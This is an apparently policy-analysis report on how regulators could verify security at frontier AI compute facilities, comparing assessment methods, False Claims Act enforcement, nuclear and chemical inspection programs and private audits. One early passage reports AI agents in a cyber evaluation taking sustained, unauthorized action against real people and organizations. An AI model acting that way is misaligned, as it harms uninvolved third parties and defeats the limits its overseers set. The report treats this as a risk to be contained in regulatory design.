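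Adversarial testing, in which skilled testers try to break in, comes closest of the three to measuring security. It can also show whether anyone notices the intrusion. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA described test attacks on two critical infrastructure organizations. At both, its testers gained control of the systems that manage accounts, but only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organizations are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a list of installed controls could easily have missed the difference between them.

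A failed break-in is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have missed a route that a stronger attacker would find. AI models have made such tests cheaper but have not removed this problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that in challenges against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of those rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". If a test had the same 39% chance of finding a hard flaw at a frontier facility, it would miss the flaw 61% of the time. Three independent tests would all miss it 23% of the time, and repeated tests with one model are not really independent.

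AI agents used as testers can also get out of control. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A regulator that used such an agent near valuable model weights would need to strictly limit what the agent could reach, which would make the test less realistic.

| Method | What it finds best | What it can miss |
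|---|---|---|
| Visit every three years | Misread requirements, poor procedures, forgotten systems that staff mention | Anything that changes after the visit |
| Continuous automated evidence | Known faults that reappear | Unlisted systems, faults without a check, falsified reports |
| Adversarial testing | Combinations of small faults, and a security team that doesn't notice | Routes the testers did not try, attackers stronger than the testers |

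A frontier facility would need site visits, automated checks and penetration testing because each has different weaknesses. Visits would establish which systems exist, automated checks would monitor those systems, and testers would look for what the other two had missed. The Pentagon already offers contractors free automated penetration testing through the National Security Agency, and GAO reports that more than 500 had used it as of August 2025. The service is voluntary and separate from CMMC certification.

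### Assessors' findings as a target

More testing also produces more descriptions of a site's weaknesses, which would be very useful to an intruder. A good report on a frontier facility would describe where the weights are, which faults remain unfixed and how the testers got in.

In January 2024 hackers broke into CISA's online tool for regulating high-risk chemical plants. The tool held the plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it warned the companies that someone might have seen it.

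CMMC similarly concentrates information, since one Pentagon system stores the assessment data for Levels 2 and 3. The assessing firms are another possible target. Their own networks only have to meet Level 2, which is reasonable when a firm assesses machine shops at that level. But if the same firm held a report on a site built to stop a foreign intelligence service, that service would probably attack the firm first.

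The regulator could require assessors to protect their findings at least as well as the site protects its weights. Most firms would find it cheaper to keep the details at the site, on a computer with no outside connection, and send the regulator only the result for each requirement. The regulator's staff would then have to travel to read the full report, which would make it harder to compare sites or spot a lenient assessor. If a fault would let someone reach the weights, the operator should repair it right away, or at least block the route, before any description of it leaves the building.

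## The False Claims Act as a penalty for false security claims

Assessors and the Pentagon both rely on what Harlow Machining tells them. The main penalty for lying to either comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The Act lets the government recover several times what it lost and rewards private people who expose fraud. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* points out that suspending CMMC's third-party phase left this liability in place. The Act arguably matters more now, because self-assessment has become the Pentagon's main check.

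### One invoice from Harlow

Suppose Harlow's owner knows that the company's true score is 90 but posts 110, wins a Navy order, and sends a $50,000 invoice for missile housings. To win a case, the government would have to prove a claim, falsity, knowledge and materiality.

The invoice is the claim because it asks for government money. The posted score isn't a claim, but the Act also covers a false statement that helps get a false claim paid. Harlow would face the same risk if it were a subcontractor, because a bill to a larger contractor can also count as a claim if government money pays it.

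Falsity is harder to show because the invoice may be accurate about the price and the number of housings, and the housings may be perfect. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), in which a mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance program, for treatment by unqualified staff. The Court held that a bill can be false if it describes what the company supplied but leaves out a breach of an important requirement, because the description is then a misleading half-truth. Harlow's case is easier because the score of 110 is untrue.

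Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of knowledge covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), two pharmacy chains argued that they weren't liable if a reasonable person could have read the pricing rules their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed when it made the claim. So a lawyer can't defend Harlow's owner merely by finding, years later, a reading of the NIST list that would justify the 110.

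An IT manager who honestly thinks that planned controls earn points has not knowingly made a false claim, and neither has an owner who has never heard of the forgotten file server. But an owner who tells the staff not to look for old servers until the form is signed has probably made one knowingly. The Act's coverage of deliberate ignorance would be just as useful against an executive at a frontier facility.

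*Escobar* also sets the test for materiality. A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard demanding, and the government can't meet it just by labeling a requirement a condition of payment. If the government regularly pays in full despite knowing that companies break the requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. Contractors can therefore cite the Pentagon's past tolerance in their defense, including the lax oversight that the 2019 audit found.

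The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne made a similar argument, that the Pentagon had never expected full compliance. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2019, and the company settled for $9 million in 2022. CMMC should make materiality easier to prove. Harlow had four failures that the rule doesn't let it postpone, so it could not honestly claim even conditional status, and the false score made it eligible for the order.

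If Harlow loses, it owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 was roughly $14,300 to $28,600. The loss is hard to measure because the Navy did get its housings. Suppose Harlow sent 12 invoices totaling $600,000, and a court decides the poor security made the work worth 20% less. The loss is $120,000, which triples to $360,000. The 12 penalties add between $171,600 and $343,200, so Harlow would owe between $531,600 and $703,200.

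### The challenge to private lawsuits

Harlow's former IT manager could bring this case without waiting for a prosecutor, as a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf. The relator files the complaint under seal, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a successful relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, and suits by relators accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

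The Act would be much weaker without relators, and their right to sue is being challenged in court. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that relators are officers of the United States, whom the president must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected this on September 1, 2026. Branch (2026), writing for the court in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, reasoned that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, earns at most a single reward, and cannot pass to another relator.

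The court sent two other arguments back to the Florida judge: that the Constitution gives only the president the power to enforce federal law, and that the president has too little control over relators to make sure they enforce it faithfully. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have invited such challenges, and expects the Court to take up the issue soon. An appeal pending in the Fifth Circuit raises the same issue, and two judges there have urged their court to reconsider its 2001 decision upholding relators' suits. The Third Circuit heard a similar case in March 2026 but sent it to a mediator.

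In November, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026), a relator's suit over COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had at first declined to join the suit, then intervened to end it. The decision may help the Act's defenders because it makes the president's control over relators look fairly strong. But one of the government's reasons was that the suit conflicted with public health policy, and a department that depended on a frontier facility could make a similar argument about national security. A relator who exposes a false statement that officials would rather ignore can't necessarily make them act on it.

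### Who found the false claims

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the Pentagon in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the Pentagon's database for another 11 months and corrected it only after the government served a subpoena. The company admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the whistleblower who brought the case was MORSECORP's head of security, who received $851,000.

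In December 2020 Georgia Tech and its research corporation reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that there was no campus-wide IT system and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a lab doing cyber-defense research for the Pentagon had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021. The research corporation agreed to pay $875,000, including $201,250 for two former members of the university's cybersecurity team who had sued, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The settlement took three years and was far smaller than expected, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

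Raytheon allegedly lacked even a system security plan for an internal development system that it used on 29 Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* says that a former director of engineering brought the case and received $1,512,000. Nightwing was also a party to the settlement because it had acquired the business in 2024, although the alleged conduct ended in 2021. A compute license would need a similar rule, or an operator could escape liability for past statements by selling the site.

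LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, is the only one of these contractors that the Pentagon's own assessors, DIBCAC, exposed. It gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but DIBCAC scored it at minus 170 in 2024. The company had received more than $682,000 under two Navy contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). It paid a $507,144 settlement in June 2026, double the $253,572 designated as restitution. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* names no relator.

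The case most like Harlow's involved a precision machining supplier that allegedly failed to protect technical drawings of the parts it made. A former quality control manager sued, and the supplier paid $421,234 in December 2025, as Mayer Brown reports.

Apart from MORSECORP, these contractors settled allegations that no court had tested. Insiders raised the allegations against four of the five. C3PAOs were barely certifying contractors before 2025, so these cases don't show that they would have missed the problems. But relators knew things that an assessor would have had trouble learning in a few weeks, such as what the company's managers knew when they reported a score.

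All of these cases were slow. LOGZONE settled almost five years after its false score, and the Raytheon relator sued in 2021 and settled in 2025. The Act can punish a false statement about a frontier facility, but a regulator could not wait years for a settlement before ordering repairs.

Cyber cases still account for a tiny share of the money recovered under the Act. By Mayer Brown's figures, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cyber settlements in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of the year's total. Most of the rest came from health care. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes large judgments on appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a drug company, so the government may never collect all of it.

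Cyber recoveries had more than tripled in each of the previous two years, which implies at most about $17 million in fiscal 2024 and $6 million in fiscal 2023. The growth may not have lasted, since Secureframe's record of CMMC news lists only one such settlement, LOGZONE's, in the first eight months of 2026.

A contractor can be liable under the False Claims Act even if no one has broken into its systems. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees these cases, said in January 2026 that they are about misrepresentation, "not about data breaches." The same rule makes sense for a compute license. A huge penalty whenever a foreign intelligence service broke in would give a company a reason to hide the intrusion, while a penalty for false statements gives it a reason to report the fault.

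### False statements to assessors and by them

Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges over what a company told its assessors. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a contractor. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies the contractor as Accenture. The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) says Hillmer claimed a cloud platform met FedRAMP's High requirements despite repeated warnings that it lacked access controls, logging and monitoring. Hillmer also allegedly told colleagues to hide the platform's true state from third-party assessors during tests and demonstrations.

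Hillmer is charged with wire fraud, major fraud against the United States, and obstruction of a federal audit. Wire fraud alone carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The charges are unproven, and the law presumes Hillmer innocent. If the allegations are true, the company staged a demonstration for its assessors, which reveals a serious weakness in outside assessment. Assessors can reduce this risk by choosing the tests on the day and running them without the company's help.

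No C3PAO or FedRAMP assessor appears to have paid a settlement or lost a case under the Act. One could still be liable, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to present a false claim. A C3PAO that certified Harlow without testing anything would cause a false claim when Harlow used the certificate to bill the Navy. An assessor who tried to test properly but carelessly missed the file server would not be liable, because the Act requires at least recklessness.

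Financial auditors have paid in comparable circumstances. In 2018 the accounting firm Deloitte agreed to pay $149.5 million, without a finding of liability, over its audits of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender that made government-insured loans and later collapsed in a fraud. The government alleged that Deloitte's audits had fallen short of professional standards and let the lender keep issuing those loans. Security assessors may have avoided such payments so far because their programs are young, or because prosecutors find it hard to prove what an assessor knew.

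### Whether cheating pays

Suppose Harlow's owner cares only about money. If complying costs C and getting caught costs L, cheating pays as long as the chance of getting caught is below C divided by L. The Small Business Administration's upper estimate of C for a small firm that assesses itself is $388,600. If LOGZONE's $507,144 is the only penalty, the threshold is about 77%, so an owner who expected a 50% chance of getting caught would still cheat.

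This calculation omits several costs. A company that wants to keep its Pentagon customers has to do the security work after getting caught, so cheating only postpones that expense. It also has to pay lawyers and may lose contracts, and a court could order it to pay much more than LOGZONE paid to settle. The table adds these costs one at a time, using guesses of $250,000 for lawyers and $500,000 for lost profits.

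| Costs if the company gets caught | Total | Chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $507,144 | 77% |
| Settlement and delayed security work | $895,744 | 43% |
| Those costs and lawyers | $1,145,744 | 34% |
| Those costs and lost profits | $1,645,744 | 24% |
| All of these, but with a judgment for triple LOGZONE's contract payments instead of a settlement | $3,184,600 | 12% |

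The cost of compliance matters just as much. The settlement alone would deter a firm that could comply for $100,000, even if the chance of getting caught were only 20%.

The real chance is probably lower than any of these figures. Nobody knows how many companies knowingly overstate their scores, but if 5% of the 80,000 that need a Level 2 certificate did, there would be 4,000 of them. Even if all nine of fiscal 2025's cyber settlements had been with such companies, each would have had about a 0.2% chance of getting caught that year, or 2% over ten years. The penalty would have to exceed $17 million to deter an owner facing those odds, and most machine shops would go bankrupt long before paying that much. If only 400 companies were lying, the ten-year chance would be about 20%, which is enough to deter some of them.

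So the Act's penalties alone probably don't deter a small company that thinks this way. Many owners don't think this way, and the low scores contractors admit in CyberSheath's surveys suggest that many are honest or at least nervous. More inspections would help more than bigger fines, because a small company can't pay more than it has.

A large company can pay, but a settlement may be too small for it to notice. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud* puts restitution at $4.2 million of the $8.4 million that Raytheon and Nightwing paid. It describes the rest as interest, but the total is exactly twice the restitution, which looks more like the double damages in LOGZONE's case. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, had sales of about $81 billion in 2024, so the whole settlement equaled less than an hour of its sales.

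### A license holder that sends no invoice

A more basic limitation for compute licensing is that the Act generally doesn't penalize lies to the government that don't involve government money. Suppose an AI developer tells the regulator that only named employees can access its weights, although dozens of former employees still can. The developer gets its license, trains a model and sells access to the public. Because it hasn't asked for any government money, there is no claim and generally no case under the Act.

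The Act does cover companies that knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government, such as customs duties. If the license fee depended on the size of the site, a developer that understated the number of its chips to pay less could be liable. A developer that lied about its access controls would probably not be liable on this ground, even if the lie saved it from a fine. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit by an employee of the chemical company DuPont, who argued that DuPont owed the government penalties for failing to report gas leaks. The court held that a company does not owe a fine until it is imposed.

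Most of the likely license holders sell to the government. In 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five largest owners of AI computing power, won places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Meta, the other company in the top five, builds its data centers mainly for its own products and depends much less on federal business.

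These contracts give the government limited leverage because the lie has to matter to a particular payment. If an operator runs the Navy's email in one data hall and trains a model in another, a false statement about the second hall doesn't make the email invoice false. The Raytheon case was different because the company allegedly used the noncompliant system for work on the contracts themselves.

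Congress could close part of this gap by making a valid, honestly obtained license a condition of all of an operator's federal contracts. A lie about the training hall could then make an invoice for unrelated work, such as running the Navy's email, a false claim. Under *Escobar*, though, the condition would matter only if agencies enforced it. If they kept buying from an operator after learning that it had misled the regulator, the operator could argue that the license was never material. The condition also would not reach a developer that had no federal contracts or gave them up.

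### Other penalties for a false statement

The closest existing substitute is the federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully about something material to a federal agency's work. It applies even when no money changes hands, so it would cover the developer's lie about former employees. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, which could deter an executive whose company could easily pay a fine.

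But prosecutors have to prove the lie beyond a reasonable doubt, and an executive who was merely reckless would probably escape conviction. Private people can't sue under this law or earn a reward. A defendant might also argue that a statement to a private assessor was not a statement to the government. The law doesn't require the speaker to address an agency directly, but a licensing statute could prevent the dispute by stating that it covers anything an operator tells an assessor.

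Prosecutors could not simply reuse the charges against Hillmer. Major fraud requires a government contract, grant or similar support worth at least $1 million, and the audit law applies to audits of people and programs that receive federal money. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a license is not property while the government still holds it, so lying to get one is not normally wire fraud.

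Revoking the license would hurt far more than a settlement like LOGZONE's, but as with GCC High, officials might be unwilling to act against something their agencies use. The threat would be more believable if officials could revoke the license for a single hall.

Civil fines are easier to adjust, but they would have to be very large. Suppose a $10 billion site has equipment that lasts five years. Each idle month loses about $167 million of its value, so admitting to a fault that takes three months to repair would cost the operator $500 million. If the operator thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed $1 billion to make honesty cheaper. A fixed maximum of a few million dollars would be too low even if detection were certain. A maximum tied to turnover, as in Singapore's law, could be high enough if it counted the operator's worldwide turnover rather than only its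 local sales.

The regulator would need a smaller fine if it made reporting a fault less expensive for operators. If an operator that reported a fault could keep the unaffected halls running during the repair, the delay might cost $50 million instead of $500 million, and a fine of just over $100 million would be enough. The Justice Department already gives contractors credit for reporting themselves. Mayer Brown describes a $1.75 million settlement in July 2025 in which a defense contractor and its private equity owner received this credit.

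Congress would have to create these fines, and it could borrow the Act's definition of knowledge so that willful blindness was no defense. Collecting them might be slow. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A fine for lying to a licensing regulator is similar enough that the regulator would probably have to go to court too.

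| Penalty | Whether it exists now | What the government has to prove | Main weakness at a frontier facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Yes | A knowing falsehood that matters to a payment | Usually no payment |
| False-statements law | Yes | A knowing and willful lie, beyond a reasonable doubt | No private suits or rewards |
| License revocation | No | Whatever the licensing law requires | Officials may need the site |
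| Civil fines | No | Could include recklessness | Have to be enormous |

All of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the lie. Since insiders exposed most of the false claims about contractors' security, a licensing law should probably include its own whistleblower program. The Act protects employees from retaliation for trying to stop violations of the Act itself, so an engineer fired by an operator for reporting a false license statement might have no claim under it.

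Congress has also protected whistleblowers in industries that don't bill the government. Workers at licensed nuclear plants have been protected from retaliation since 1978. Whistleblowers at car companies can also receive 10% to 30% of large penalties that the safety regulator collects, and in 2021 a former Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, received more than $24 million. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect employees at AI companies who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, but it would not pay them a reward.

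A whistleblower reward could matter a lot at a frontier facility if it were large enough. The $851,000 that MORSECORP's head of security received might not persuade an engineer with several million dollars in company shares to risk their career, but a 20% share of a $100 million fine would be $20 million. Large rewards also attract weak complaints, so the regulator would need staff to sort through them quickly.

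A licensing regulator would also need a secure way to receive complaints. An intruder who read a convincing complaint about former employees' access would learn which accounts to try. The False Claims Act's seal keeps a complaint from the public while the government investigates, but also from the company, which could go on running the site without fixing the fault. The regulator would have to get the accounts closed within days, and it could do so without naming the engineer by ordering a surprise inspection of all access to the weights.

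## Private assessors, government inspectors or both for a compute license

A regulator can carry out surprise inspections with its own staff or through a private firm. CMMC and FedRAMP rely mostly on private firms. The argument for copying them is roughly that the government lacks the staff to inspect every site itself, so it should accredit private firms and license the sites they certify. On this argument, accreditation can make the assessors reliable, experts can write down what they should check, and the law can punish anyone who lies to them.

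The contractor record gives each of these claims some support. The Pentagon couldn't send its own assessors to 80,000 companies every three years. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assessors are more reliable when the client doesn't choose or pay them, but CMMC and FedRAMP let the client do both. NIST wrote 110 requirements for protecting documents, but nobody has tested a standard for keeping a foreign intelligence service away from model weights. The False Claims Act has cost several contractors millions of dollars, but it would rarely apply to an operator that doesn't bill the government.

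Congress and the regulator could fix much of what is wrong with the last three claims. The claim about staff is the weakest, because it depends on the number of sites. Assessing 40 frontier facilities every year would take roughly 96 people. If the government can hire that many, supporters of private assessors have to show that private assessors would do the job better than government inspectors, not just that nobody else is available.

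### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants, with at least two at each. These resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests of important equipment and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They sometimes come in at night or on weekends. When they find a significant problem, they promptly tell the plant's operator, and the agency considers enforcement action.

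The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, a few of them at fuel plants and construction sites. The 94 reactors counted in its 2025 inspection manual share about 54 sites, which works out to almost three inspectors per site. Under the manual, the NRC also plans about 33 inspection procedures at each reactor every year, while a CMMC assessor visits once every three years.

Forty frontier facilities would need 80 resident inspectors at two per site, or about 110 at the nuclear ratio. Either number is small for a federal agency.

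Hiring on-site government inspectors would take a few years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes how the government tested the idea at nuclear plants from 1974 to 1976, assigned 20 inspectors in 1978, and had them at every operating site by 1981. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the rollout. The NRC could recruit from the Navy's nuclear program, whose people were already trained on reactors. An AI regulator would have no equally good source of people who understand AI accelerators, although the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's cyber units could supply some of the security staff.

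Resident inspectors mainly handle safety, while other teams, which include mock attackers, handle security. In 2018 the NRC carried out 192 security inspections at power plants and the most sensitive fuel plants, and 21 of the inspections involved simulated attacks, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 29*. There were about 60 such sites at the time, so this was enough to simulate an attack on each roughly every three years. A government agency can therefore run the kind of adversarial testing that CMMC leaves out below Level 3.

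Government inspectors come under pressure from industry too, though a plant can't hire a different inspector if it dislikes the one it has. Power Magazine reported that the nuclear industry had urged the NRC to cut its basic inspection hours by 20%, and by at least 25% at plants with good records. The estimated hours had grown by more than 10% since the inspection program began, mainly because of new security orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

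The Pentagon also kept its most sensitive contractors for its own team, DIBCAC. The regulation, as published in eCFR, does not set a team size, so it gives no ratio to compare with the NRC's. It does require DIBCAC's assessors to list every document they relied on, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A licensing regulator could do the same and leave the documents at the site, so that anyone who broke into the regulator's computers could not read them.

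### The chemical plant backlog

The best evidence against direct government inspection comes from chemical plants. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required sites that held dangerous chemicals to report them. The department identified the high-risk sites, and each of these had to write a security plan. Government staff were to approve the plan and then inspect the site.

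By November 2011 the department had not approved a single plan. It approved 18 in the second half of 2012 and hoped to reach 30 to 40 a month. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) projected that, at that rate, clearing the backlog of about 3,120 plans would take another 7 to 9 years. That estimate excluded about 900 sites that had yet to receive a final risk rating.

The program was certainly short of people for its size:

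| Program | Staff | Sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors, 2022 | About 150 | About 54 | Almost 3 per site |
| Chemical security, all positions, 2012 | 242 | About 3,500 | 1 per 14 sites |
| Chemical security, inspectors only, 2023 | About 100 | About 3,200 | 1 per 32 sites |
| Frontier facilities with two residents each | 80 | 40 | 2 per site |

But the program had 242 positions and about $442 million over six years, so a lack of staff doesn't explain why it approved so few plans. Reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan, so they treated the program's 18 broad performance standards as a rigid checklist. Under a later procedure, specialists in different fields took turns reading each plan, and a single quality reviewer then checked every plan. A licensing regulator with 80 inspectors could easily make the same mistakes. If a frontier facility's plan took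 ten times as long to review as a chemical plant's, 40 plans would take 10 to 13 months even at the rate the department hoped to reach.

The department worked through the backlog much faster than GAO had projected. By April 2015 only about 900 plans were left, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that the department would finish them in 9 to 12 months. Officials credited a more efficient review, better guidance and a new case management system. FedRAMP cleared its queue ten years later with similar changes, so slow review seems to be an organizational problem that can affect both public and private assessment.

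The first chemical inspections found that 34 of 69 sites had missed at least one deadline in their own security plans. According to an HSToday article, inspectors later carried out about 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them. The department had more trouble deciding which sites to inspect, because it relied on what companies told it. GAO estimated that 44% of sites with a toxic release risk had misreported how far a dangerous cloud could spread. One reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was 2.4. A licensing regulator would have less trouble choosing sites, since it can estimate the size of a data center from satellite images and power use.

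The program ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary program. GAO's *Chemical Security*, from September 2026, reports that active staff supporting chemical security then fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. The agency no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review, so when inspectors left, the agency lost some of what they had learned.

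The risk that Congress lets an inspection program lapse is a stronger objection to government inspectors than the backlog. The NRC has lasted because it has a permanent statute and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A compute regulator would need both, or one missed vote in Congress could leave frontier facilities without inspectors.

If Congress set the licensing threshold low enough to cover 1,000 data centers, two resident inspectors per site would mean 2,000 inspectors, and the claim that the government lacks the staff would again be convincing.

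### Three events under four designs

There are four main ways to divide the work. A private firm could certify the site, as in CMMC. A private firm could write a report and leave the decision to an official, as in FedRAMP. Government employees could both assess the site and make the decision. Or government inspectors could lead the assessment and hire private specialists for the parts they can't do themselves.

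Suppose a company called Larkfield trains its models at a frontier facility with two halls, and opens a third in March. In May an assessor finds that a single administrator can copy a full set of weights without anyone else's approval. Larkfield disputes the finding, saying that its limits on outbound traffic would stop the administrator from getting the copy out of the building.

| Design | Third hall opens | Administrator can copy weights alone | Larkfield disputes the finding |
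|---|---|---|---|
| Private certification | Larkfield books its usual firm | The firm refuses a certificate or makes it conditional | The firm reviews its own work, then the accreditor decides |
| Private report, official decision | A firm tests the hall and an official amends the license | The official restricts the hall, sets a deadline or accepts the risk | The official hears both sides and decides |
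| Government inspection | Resident inspectors test the hall before weights arrive | The inspectors report it that day and the agency can order a halt | A different team in the agency reviews it, then a court |
| Government inspection with private specialists | Inspectors test the hall with a chip expert they have hired | The inspectors act, with the expert's advice on how easy a theft would be | An expert from another firm repeats the test |

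### Private certification and the Illinois audits

Private certification needs the fewest officials. Assessment firms can pay accelerator experts the market rate, and they don't stop work when Congress fails to pass a budget. Larkfield could open its third hall quickly, because its assessor would want to keep it as a client and could probably send a team within weeks. If Larkfield also had sites abroad, it could show the same certificate to several governments. Singapore already plans to use existing commercial certificates where it can.

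The administrator's access is harder to deal with. Under rules like CMMC's, the firm might issue a conditional certificate, and the regulator might see that status but not the reason for it. If Larkfield objected, the accreditor would settle the dispute. Private bodies alone would then judge whether a foreign government could steal a model by recruiting one employee.

Illinois has come closest to requiring something like this for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, makes the largest frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep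 it compliant. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The audit covers a company, not a data center, and much of it concerns promises the developer writes itself. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and cybersecurity is among the subjects the framework must address, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor could confirm that Larkfield follows its framework even if the framework has no rule requiring a second person to approve copying weights.

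The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it does not appear to create an accreditor to check this. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies*, opponents of the bill pointed out that no nationally recognized standards for auditing AI exist. Their objection is fair for now, because two competent auditors could reasonably test quite different things, and a developer could pick the one who runs fewer tests.

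The rules on independence are more specific. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the only exception is payment for the audit, which can't depend on the result. Read strictly, this would keep an auditor from also selling the developer advice, which goes further than CMMC's three-year ban. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

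The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly gives any Illinois agency the right to see the full audit report. The developer has to keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, and the public gets a high-level summary within 30 days. So the people who could act on a serious finding might never read it unless the attorney general went to court for it. The maximum penalty of $3 million per violation is also far below the fines that would make honesty the cheaper choice at a $10 billion site.

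Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates too much in an industry with very few companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees, working in approved units inside the companies, make many safety findings on its behalf. Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA's own engineers had not properly understood the software, partly because Boeing had not told them how much more powerful it had become during development. Congress tightened the FAA's control over these units in 2020 but kept them, since the agency could not easily replace Boeing's engineers and the country has only one large maker of airliners. An FAA order on the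 Boeing 777 (Federal Register, 2024) still lets Boeing's unit approve alternative repairs to the lightning protection on engine fuel lines. A private assessor is more independent than a unit inside the company, but if the regulator's staff stop examining sites themselves, they could lose the ability to tell a good assessment from a bad one, as the FAA did.

Private certification is therefore a reasonable choice when there are many sites, many competing assessment firms and a detailed standard. It fails when a few assessment firms depend on a few operators for business, or when nobody in government reads the findings.

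### A private report and an official's decision

Leaving the decision to an official solves part of this problem with few staff. If an official spent four weeks a year on the reports from each site, 40 sites would need only four full-time officials. The official responsible for Larkfield would learn exactly what the assessor had found about its administrator. They could let the third hall run but keep the most valuable weights out of it until Larkfield required a second person's approval. They would also have to sign the decision.

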